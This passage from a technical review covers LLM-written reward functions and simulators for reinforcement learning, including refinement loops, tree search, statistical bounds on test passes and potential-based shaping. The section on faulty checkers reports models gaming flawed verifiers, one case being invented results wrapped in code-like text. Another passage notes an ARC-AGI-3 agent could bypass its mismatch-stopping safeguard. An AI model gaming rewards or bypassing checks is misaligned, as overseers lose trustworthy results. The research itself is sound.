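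The model then receives its old function, the measurements, any warnings and a standing list of common mistakes, and writes a new function. It can do this up to three times before full training. In the DoorKey run with the bonus for holding the key, the first function reached 29% success in its probe. The model removed the repeated bonus and added one for getting further across the maze, which raised success to 67%. Larger one-time bonuses raised it to 78%. After full training, the last version succeeded 99% of the time.

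Over ten runs per task, the average success rates were:

| Task | Environment's reward only | One generated function | After refinement | Hand-written function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The first two rows are impressive, but on LavaGap and FourRooms the agent did best with no generated reward, and refinement recovered only part of the lost performance. Anyone using these methods should include a run with only the environment's own reward.

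### How much of the gain comes from the diagnosis

Refinement gives the model more attempts, more training episodes, measurements, warnings and the list of common mistakes. Wang and colleagues ran controls to separate their effects.

The three probes bring the total to 4,500 episodes, but the extra training isn't the main cause of the improvement. Training on a single generated function for that long gave 57.9% on DoorKey and 54.8% on KeyCorridor, well below the refined results.

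The list of common mistakes seems to matter a great deal:

| What the model receives with its old code | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Measurements and the fixed list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Measurements, the list and warnings from the probe | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The fixed list accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the top and bottom rows on DoorKey and nearly four fifths on KeyCorridor. The list is the same for every function, so it needs no probe run. The extra gain from the warnings is too uncertain to distinguish from chance on either task.

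If a fixed list does most of the work, it could go into the first prompt. In a stricter comparison both versions received the list and a full description of the interface, and each pair of runs started from the same function:

| Model and task | First function | After refinement | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
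| Opus 5, DoorKey | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for making six comparisons, but this is only weak evidence against refinement because the experiment was too small to detect a gain that appears in fewer than half the runs. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement improved four of the ten runs and left six unchanged. The test calculates how often chance would produce a result this extreme if each change were equally likely to be up or down. Four changes have 16 possible patterns, and two of them (all up and all down) are this extreme, so the probability is 2/16, or 12.5%. Correcting for six comparisons multiplies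 it by six, to 75%. The size of the four improvements doesn't affect this result.

Wang and colleagues also tried a small Eureka-style search with the same number of model calls and training episodes. Haiku wrote two functions, the program probed both, and Haiku then revised the better one twice using measurements but no warnings. This gave 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the version with warnings. Neither difference is significant, but the results give no evidence that the warnings work better than a plain search.

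To see which warnings mattered, Wang and colleagues removed each rule in turn and repeated the experiment three times, but so few runs can prove little. Removing the rule for stalled learning lowered success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 18%, yet that rule could not have produced any warnings, so the whole drop must have come from chance. In the same test, removing the flooding rule raised success from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign of false alarms, but it could equally be chance.

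False alarms are still plausible. Suppose a reward function gives 0.5 for getting the key and 0.5 for opening the door, and during the probe the agent gets the key in 90% of episodes and opens the door in 30%. Its average reward is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6, but it has not yet reached the goal, so the flooding warning appears even though the agent is learning the right steps in the right order.

### Rules that don't fit the task

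The flooding rule gave a false warning every time on the running robots. Hopper and HalfCheetah have no finish line, so the program recorded a success rate of zero in every episode, even though a decent HalfCheetah run earned a reward of around 2,000. High reward with no success triggers the warning, and the model responded by removing parts of the reward that had been working.

Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that triggers a warning if the average return barely changes between the first and second halves of the probe, or falls by more than 10%. The false alarms stopped, but the agents did not clearly improve. On HalfCheetah the average return was 2,215, compared with 2,190 for a single generated function.

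On Hopper, the bottleneck was training time. The three probes add 600 episodes to a full run of 1,000. Agents that trained on the environment's own reward for all 1,600 episodes reached 882, while the original refinement method reached 525 with the same number of episodes.

### A larger search

RF-Agent belongs at the other end of the scale, with 80 functions for each IsaacGym task and 512 for each two-handed one. Eureka keeps only the best function of each round. RF-Agent keeps them all in a tree, where each branch leads from a function to its revised versions. To decide which function to revise next, it calculates

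$$\tilde{Q} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + v\right)$$

for each option. $\tilde{Q}$ is the score of that branch on a scale from 0 to 1, $N$ is the number of times the search has visited it, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the same count for the function it came from. The last term, $v$, comes from the language model's own rating of the function. The weight λ starts at 0.4 and shrinks to zero.

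Suppose one branch scores 1 after eight visits and another scores 0.6 after one. Without $v$, their totals at the start are 1.30 and 1.46, so the search tries the second branch, which scores lower but is less explored. Once λ has fallen to 0.1, the totals are 1.08 and 0.81, and the search returns to the first.

Some revision prompts ask for a new term or different weights, some ask the model to combine several good functions, and others ask for a function unlike any in the tree.

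Before writing each function, the model states its idea in a sentence, and later prompts include that sentence. The code may not match the sentence, because the model wrote something else or changed the code to fix a crash. RF-Agent therefore has the model describe the finished code and replaces the old sentence with the new description. Without this step, the score on a task where a robot hand turns an object fell from 22.5 to 18.6. On the running ant task, it fell from 6.2 to 5.9, well within the variation between runs.

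This realignment changes the description but not the code. For LaRe's HumanoidStandup function, it might at best have replaced "keeps the torso upright" with an accurate description, and the formula would still not keep the torso upright.

Gao and colleagues report that RF-Agent clearly beat Eureka on the seven IsaacGym tasks. With GPT-4o, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00, on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the task measure and 1 is the result of training on the hand-written reward. But more than half of RF-Agent's total comes from one task, opening a cabinet. The hand-written reward there was hardly better than the task measure (0.11 against 0.04), so dividing by that small difference gave RF-Agent a score of almost 11. Without that task, RF-Agent's lead shrinks to about 1.34 against 1.19.

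The search took an average of nine hours per IsaacGym task on four graphics cards, or roughly 27 minutes of one card's time per function. It took 40 hours on the two-handed tasks. The language model calls for the whole search on the ant task cost 32 cents.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

When several functions are equally good, the highest-scoring one looks better than it is through luck alone, and the effect grows with the number of functions tested. With normally distributed noise, the highest of five scores is about 1.2 standard deviations above the true average, the highest of 16 about 1.8 and the highest of 400 about three.

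Usually the functions do differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. If both the differences and the noise are roughly normal, the real part is on average

$$\text{true lead} = \text{measured lead} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{gen}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{gen}} + \sigma^2_{\text{train}}}$$

The fraction of the lead that is real equals the share of the variance that comes from the code. On Hopper, that share was an estimated 7%, and single runs had a standard deviation of 101 points. The best of 16 functions would seem to beat the average by about 178 points, but only about 12 of those points would be real. On DoorKey, the share was 96%, so nearly all of the lead would be real.

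*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the same effect in loops that repeatedly replace the current version with one that scores better on a small set of test items. After 19 generations, the gain on those items exceeded the gain on 300 fresh items by 10.8 points with a set of 16 items and by 1.8 points with a set of 256. Shrinking the scores by a formula removed most of the average error, but with 16 items the corrected gain could still be several points too high or too low in a particular setting.

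Retraining the winner with new seeds is still the dependable remedy. Gao and colleagues tested their winners on five seeds that the search had not used, and Ma and colleagues did five new training runs for each final function. This gives a fair estimate for the winning function, but a developer with one restart instead of five can't use it to predict how good a function to expect.

### When to run a probe

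The 462 replies in the stricter comparison by Wang and colleagues cost an estimated $9.49, or about two cents each, while a probe can occupy a graphics card for half an hour. Drawing more samples is therefore the better use of money as long as few candidates pass the quick checks, or those that pass all behave the same on recorded episodes. Once several pass and behave differently, further samples only add more candidates, and a way to choose between them is needed.

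A probe is a good way to choose if a trusted task measure exists and the choice of function matters more than extra training would. Wang and colleagues tested both uses of the same 1,500 episodes:

| Task | One function, 3,000 episodes | One function, 4,500 episodes | Best of three by probe, then 3,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 58.3% | 57.9% | 92.3% |
| KeyCorridor | 31.2% | 54.8% | 60.1% |

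On DoorKey, extra training did not help, while choosing with the probes came close to the best result that any choice among three functions could give. If functions have an average success rate of m, the best of three can average at most 1 − (1 − m)³, which is 93% for DoorKey and 67% for KeyCorridor. On KeyCorridor, the probes did only slightly better than longer training. On Hopper, even a perfect choice among three functions would add about 23 points, while 600 more episodes on the environment's own reward added more than 400.

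A developer with a new task can find out which case applies by probing three functions with two seeds each. If the functions' averages differ much more than the two runs of any one function do, more probes are worth running. Otherwise, it is probably better to train longer, or to run longer probes if the agents have barely begun to learn.

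## What a passed check guarantees

A function that has passed its tests and a probe run can still be wrong. For some kinds of test, a short calculation gives an upper bound on how often the function will be wrong, but the calculation relies on assumptions that learning systems tend to break.

### What N passes prove

Suppose a developer tests a generated simulator on N independent random episodes and it predicts every step correctly. Let e be the probability that the simulator makes an error somewhere in such an episode. The chance of passing all N tests is (1 − e)ᴺ, which is never more than exp(−eN). If e were above ln(1/δ)/N, this chance would be less than δ. With confidence 1 − δ, therefore,

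$$e \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. So the error probability is at most about 1% after 300 passes, and about 0.1% after 3,000. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) applies this bound to programs that simulate games. The bound holds for a program of any length and an environment of any size.

The tests have to be independent. If a humanoid lies on the floor for a whole episode, 300 consecutive states from that episode amount to little more than one test, so counting episodes is safer than counting steps.

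The code must also be finished before the developer draws the tests. A program that simply stored 300 test episodes and their correct outcomes would pass every test and could be wrong about everything else. A loop that repairs code until it passes a fixed set of tests has a milder form of the same problem. Aguilar Martín derives a bound that still holds in this case. With confidence 1 − δ, any program of up to ℓ bits that passes has an error probability of at most

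$$\frac{(\ell+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

For a program of 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters, getting this limit below 1% would take nearly 700,000 tests. Drawing new tests after the last repair takes far fewer, since 300 are enough for a 1% limit. If the code can go through ten rounds of repair and new tests, it has ten chances to pass by luck. Dividing δ by ten allows for this and raises the limit from 1% to 1.8%.

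Passing a test limits only the errors that the test can detect. Three hundred passes on LaRe's random states would show that a function crashes on at most about 1% of such states, but not that its factors are right. In one of Aguilar Martín's experiments, GPT-5.4 wrote a simulator for a version of tic-tac-toe that hides the centre square from both players. The rules in the prompt left out which square was hidden. The simulator predicted every next state correctly, but a check of next states never calls its function for what each player can see, which was right only 2% of the time.

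### When the agent leaves the tested states

The bound also assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the tests. Developers often test on random play, but a trained agent does not play randomly. In a task with b possible actions, a random player makes any particular sequence of d moves with probability at least 1/bᵈ, while a trained agent may make those moves in every episode. An error can therefore be up to bᵈ times as likely in the agent's episodes as in random play. With MiniGrid's seven actions and five moves, the factor is 16,807, so a 1% limit on the error rate in random play puts no limit on the rate in the agent's episodes. This is the worst case, and the real factor is often much smaller.

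A planner can exploit an error just as a learner does, but within a single decision. If a simulator mistakenly lets the agent walk through a locked door, the planner picks the route through the door because it looks shortest.

### A simulator that passes and loses

Aguilar Martín measured the harm such a mismatch causes in a small chess-like game. Each side has infantry, cavalry and a general on a 5×5 board, and capturing the enemy general wins. If both generals are alive after 100 moves, a tiebreak added for the study gives the win to the side with more pieces. The tiebreak decides about 2.5% of games between random players, but about half of the games between competent planners.

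GPT-5.4-mini received the rules without the tiebreak and 40 random games, and wrote a simulator. The check accepted the simulator only if it reproduced every move and result in those games. A planner then used the accepted simulator to choose its moves against a second planner that had the real rules. Both planners used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and explores the promising ones most.

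To isolate the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín also tested a hand-written simulator that was correct apart from the tiebreak. These are the results, with a draw counted as half a win:

| Simulator behind the planner | Win rate | Loss compared with a fair game |
|---|---|---|
| The real rules | 0.495 | – |
| Hand-written, no tiebreak | 0.404 | 0.091 |
| By GPT-5.4-mini, from rules without the tiebreak | 0.345 | 0.154 |
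| By GPT-5.4-mini, from the complete rules | 0.471 | 0.024 |

The first two rows are based on 2,400 games each, and their 95% intervals (0.475 to 0.515 and 0.384 to 0.424) do not overlap. The third row covers only the nine of 20 simulators that passed the check. For each of these nine, none of the 40 sampled games had ended by the tiebreak, and every simulator with at least one such game in its sample failed. The larger loss in the third row is probably due to other small faults in the generated code.

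A simulator without the tiebreak was correct on at least 98% of the states its planner visited, because the rule matters only at the end of a game. Averaging over states makes the error look negligible, even though the missing rule decides many games.

The study has a single author and uses small board games. Aguilar Martín chose the tiebreak because it is rare in random play but important in skilled play, and such rules may be uncommon. Of five extra rules tried in Connect Four, the three with a strong effect decided between 12% and 38% of random games, so a sample of 40 games would almost certainly include games decided by each. The experiment shows that code can score perfectly on random play and still have a serious fault, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

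### Calculating the expected harm

If a rule comes into play in a share r of random games, it is absent from one game with probability 1 − r and from N independent games with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. Suppose the code lacks the rule and this lowers the planner's win rate by a fixed amount, the play cost. The expected harm after the check is then

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{play cost} \times (1 - r)^N$$

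For a rule that decides 2.5% of random games and has a play cost of 0.091, this gives:

| Random games in the check | Chance of missing the rule | Expected loss in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 0.071 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.007 |

Getting the chance of a miss below 5% takes 119 games, and about 3,000 if the rule decides one random game in 1,000.

Measuring how much a wrong simulator worsens the planner's play requires many games, but this loss can't exceed the probability that the planner's search queries the simulator about an affected position at some point in a game. If the right and wrong simulators run with the same random numbers, they return the same results until the first such query, so the planner makes the same moves. If no such query occurs, the two games end identically.

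The formula assumes that the code will be right once the check exposes the error. In this study, the language models did not correct the error from examples alone. In 120 runs, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini received new random games after each failure, and no run produced the tiebreak. Aguilar Martín then noticed that the error messages left out the expected results. With better messages, 12 more runs also failed to produce the tiebreak. A Claude Sonnet model detected the mismatch but kept the draw because it "already matched the specification". When the prompt stated the rule, GPT-5.4-mini implemented it on the first attempt. Completing the prompt may therefore help more than supplying examples.

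### Beacon

Aguilar Martín invented a game called Beacon to show how wide the gap between random and skilled play can be. Each of two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1. They take turns until each has made eight moves. At every move, one of two actions is safe and the other loses at once. The safe action depends on the player's type and on how many moves that player has made, so anyone who sees one safe move can work out the player's type. In the final round, each player guesses the other's type, and a player who guesses right wins if the other guesses wrong. If both guess right, they draw.

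Skilled players always reach the final round. Players who choose at random get there only by making 16 safe choices in a row, which happens in one game out of 65,536.

The faulty component, again written by hand, infers the opponent's type from the moves so far. It is right until the final round, when it returns the opposite type. A check on 2,000 random games made 8,156 comparisons and found no errors. A check of this size would miss the fault 97% of the time. The planner with the faulty component lost all 1,200 games it played. When both players had the correct component, every game was a draw.

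Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner that had the real rules exposed the fault. That game reached the final round and produced four mismatches. More generally, if a share λ of the N test games comes from a trusted player, a pass limits the error probability in that player's games to ln(1/δ)/(λN). With 600 games, half random and half from the trusted player, the limit is about 1% for each kind of play.

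The limit applies only to the way that player plays. If a new task has no trusted player, recordings of partly trained agents are probably the nearest substitute.

A search that needs no skilled player also found the fault after examining 17 positions. Beacon is an easy case because every unsafe move ends the game. In most games, the number of positions grows exponentially with depth.

### Retrying until something passes

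A system that keeps generating code until something passes also gives wrong code more chances to get through. Let p be the share of generated code that is right, t the share of right code that passes, and f the false-pass rate, meaning the share of wrong code that passes. Of all candidates, a share pt is right and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. The share of accepted code that is right is therefore

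$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a check passes all correct code and 10% of incorrect code. If 20% of 1,000 candidates are correct, 200 correct and 80 incorrect candidates pass, so 71% of the accepted code is correct. If only 5% are correct, 50 correct and 95 incorrect candidates pass, and the share of accepted code that is correct falls to 34%.

Allowing more attempts doesn't make the first function to pass more likely to be right. At p = 0.05, ten attempts produce at least one pass 79% of the time and 100 attempts almost always do, but the first function to pass is right only 34% of the time in both cases. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) credits Stroebl and colleagues (2024) with showing that false passes limit what this kind of resampling can achieve, however much computing power is available.

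The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Passing a check multiplies the odds that code is right by t/f. At p = 0.05 the odds are 1 to 19, and a check with t/f = 10 raises them to 10 to 19. For 95% of accepted code to be right, the odds must be 19 to 1, which requires t/f = 361. Even if all right code passes, the check must accept no more than about 0.3% of wrong code.

A second check helps if it catches faults that the first one misses. Two independent checks that each accept 10% of wrong code would together accept 1%, which raises the 34% to 84%. If the second check accepts exactly the same wrong code as the first, as may happen when the same model writes both, the figure stays at 34%.

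In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, a team led by the company Quome (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) accepts a simulator if it runs and respects certain invariants, such as a stock level never falling below zero. An optional further step asks a second model to criticise the code. Each check raised accuracy on a set of test questions by 24 percentage points compared with accepting code without checking it. But in an extreme case, with a weak model of three billion parameters, the procedure accepted every program, although none followed the rules in every branch. In the formula, p was 0 and f was 1, so retrying could not have helped.

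Developers can estimate f by feeding wrong code to the check. For example, they can take a working reward function, swap two action numbers or flip a sign, and count how many of the faulty versions pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests automatic checkers in a similar way before any training, by generating wrong answers and recording which ones they accept. If a check rejects all 60 faulty functions it is given, its false-pass rate could still be about 5%. That figure applies only to faults like those the developer inserted, and a language model's own mistakes may be harder to detect.

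### Training on a faulty checker

False passes can do more damage when a learner trains on the checker's results, because it may learn to produce more false passes. The best recent evidence comes from language models that learn maths or programming from an automatic pass-or-fail reward.

Random checker errors seem to do fairly little harm. Suppose a checker errs independently each time, passing a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Right answers then earn t − f more reward on average, and training still favours them as long as this difference is positive. If 40% of verdicts are flipped at random, t is 0.6 and f is 0.4, so the difference is 0.2. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lv and colleagues that found little loss even at that level, though Cai and colleagues reported a stronger effect. According to Zhang,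 a 2026 study by Plesner and colleagues found little loss with up to 15% noise.

Errors that follow a pattern can be much worse. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added different faults to the checker:

| Fault in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
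| Accepts answers close to the right one | Learning stalls below full accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Learning stalls below full accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to almost zero |

The models learned different habits from the last two faults, although the faults look alike. With "Certainly", the models began with the word and still did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", they wrote code-like text followed by an invented result. The false-pass rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome, since training could end in collapse even when that rate was very low.

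Zhang studied faults that occur naturally in a set of programming tasks. Each task comes with about three tests, and a related project supplies about 100 more. Zhang trained a small Qwen model on 250 tasks with either the original tests or the extra ones as the reward, using five seeds for each. On new tasks, the model trained with the original tests was only 0.2 percentage points behind, with a 95% upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap.

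The original tests rewarded some bad code. Zhang audited 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and found that about 48% were wrong, while the rest had failed because of quirks in the tests. But the share of false passes did not grow during training, so the model was apparently repeating mistakes it already made rather than learning to exploit the tests. This result covers small models and short training runs, and larger models might behave differently.

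The two studies are compatible. In the arithmetic experiments, one trick worked on every question, so the models had a general strategy to learn. In Zhang's tasks, each weak set of tests accepted different wrong programs. A faulty reward function for an agent is probably more like the arithmetic case, since a bonus for walking in circles is available in every episode.

A model trained on a faulty simulator can also learn the wrong thing. Schwoebel and colleagues trained a language model on examples from 128 small tasks, each with its own hidden rule, and it answered 40% of questions correctly on tasks it had not seen. When they deliberately corrupted the answers in the training examples, accuracy was 6%.

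### Testing every state and proving properties

If an environment is small enough, a developer can test every state. Aguilar Martín did this for a generated tic-tac-toe simulator, which has 5,478 reachable positions and 16,167 possible moves, and found no errors that could affect a planner. A single eight-by-eight DoorKey layout has at most 64 squares, four directions, 65 places for the key (including the agent's hands) and three door states, or 49,920 states. Trying all seven actions in each would take only about 350,000 calls, but the result would cover only that layout. A developer can't test every state of the humanoid, because each state consists of 376 continuous numbers.

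A proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The five-line DoorKey function at the start of this report is a simple example. It gives the bonus only if the scratchpad doesn't contain `had_key`, sets `had_key` whenever it gives the bonus, and never removes `had_key`. The bonuses in an episode therefore add up to at most 0.2. Unlike a bound from random tests, this bound doesn't depend on which states the agent visits.

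The proof depends on the surrounding program. If that program cleared the scratchpad mid-episode, the agent could collect the bonus again. The proof also establishes only the written claim. Proving the limit of 0.2 doesn't show that the bonus is useful, or that `info["carrying"]` means what the documentation says.

### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the environment's reward at each step, where the potential Φ gives each state a number. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this addition does not change which policy is best, even if the language model writes a wrong Φ.

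The proof relies on cancellation. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is 0 at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In an episode that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as Φ is bounded. The starting state does not depend on the agent's choices, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their order stays the same.

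Suppose the model gets DoorKey backwards and sets Φ to 1 before the agent has the key and 0 afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the agent loses 1 when it picks up the key and 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 on each step without it. If it never picks up the key, the discounted penalties over an endless episode add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. An agent that picks up the key at some point also loses exactly 1 in total, after discounting and including the steps before the pickup. The reward for reaching the goal therefore still determines which policy is better.

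The result holds under three conditions. Φ may depend only on the state, so the result does not cover a bonus for a particular action, and if Φ reads a scratchpad, the scratchpad counts as part of the state. The shaping formula and the training algorithm must use the same discount factor. Φ must also be 0 whenever the episode really ends, or the agent may get more reward by ending it in the wrong place.

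Time limits also need care. If the training program treats a cut-off after 100 steps as the end of the episode but leaves Φ at 1, the agent keeps a bonus of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any bonus on states and actions without this form changes the best policy for some environment and reward. Such a bonus may work well in a particular task, but it has no general guarantee.

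The theorem doesn't cover how quickly an agent learns. With the backwards potential, an inexperienced agent is penalized for picking up the key long before it discovers the goal, and it may never discover it. The guarantee also applies only to the environment's own reward, so if that reward was wrong, it stays wrong.

### Checks during use

A developer can also keep checking the code while the agent uses it. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games without instructions. A language model writes a Python simulator of the game, checks it against everything recorded so far, and uses it to plan. A separate program carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game's screen differs from the simulator's prediction. The model has to explain the difference before it continues.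 With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games. However, the agent could bypass this separate program and send actions to the game directly.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) later tested four versions of the agent on the same games. The version that had to reproduce all past observations exactly scored highest in all four main settings, beating the next best by 0.6 to 6.8 points. It used about two to three times as much computation, measured by a weighted count of tokens, as a version that kept only a written description of the game. It also had ready-made templates and extra tools, so the checks may not explain the whole improvement. The instructions didn't mention the program that stops on a mismatch, so its separate effect is unknown.

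A check during use tests only the states that the agent reaches, and it finds an error only after the agent has acted. In the 5×5 board game, a simulator without the tiebreak could predict every position correctly and be wrong only about the result, when the game is already over. Errors can also stay hidden because the planner avoids the actions that would reveal them. If a simulator wrongly predicts that a door will never open, the planner has no reason to try the door, so the prediction may never be tested.

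This kind of check suits simulators better than reward functions, because an environment with only a final reward provides no correct value for each step. LaRe can at least compare its decoder's total with the real reward after every episode. For other generated rewards, the developer can also track a trusted task measure and stop training if the reward keeps rising while the measure falls.
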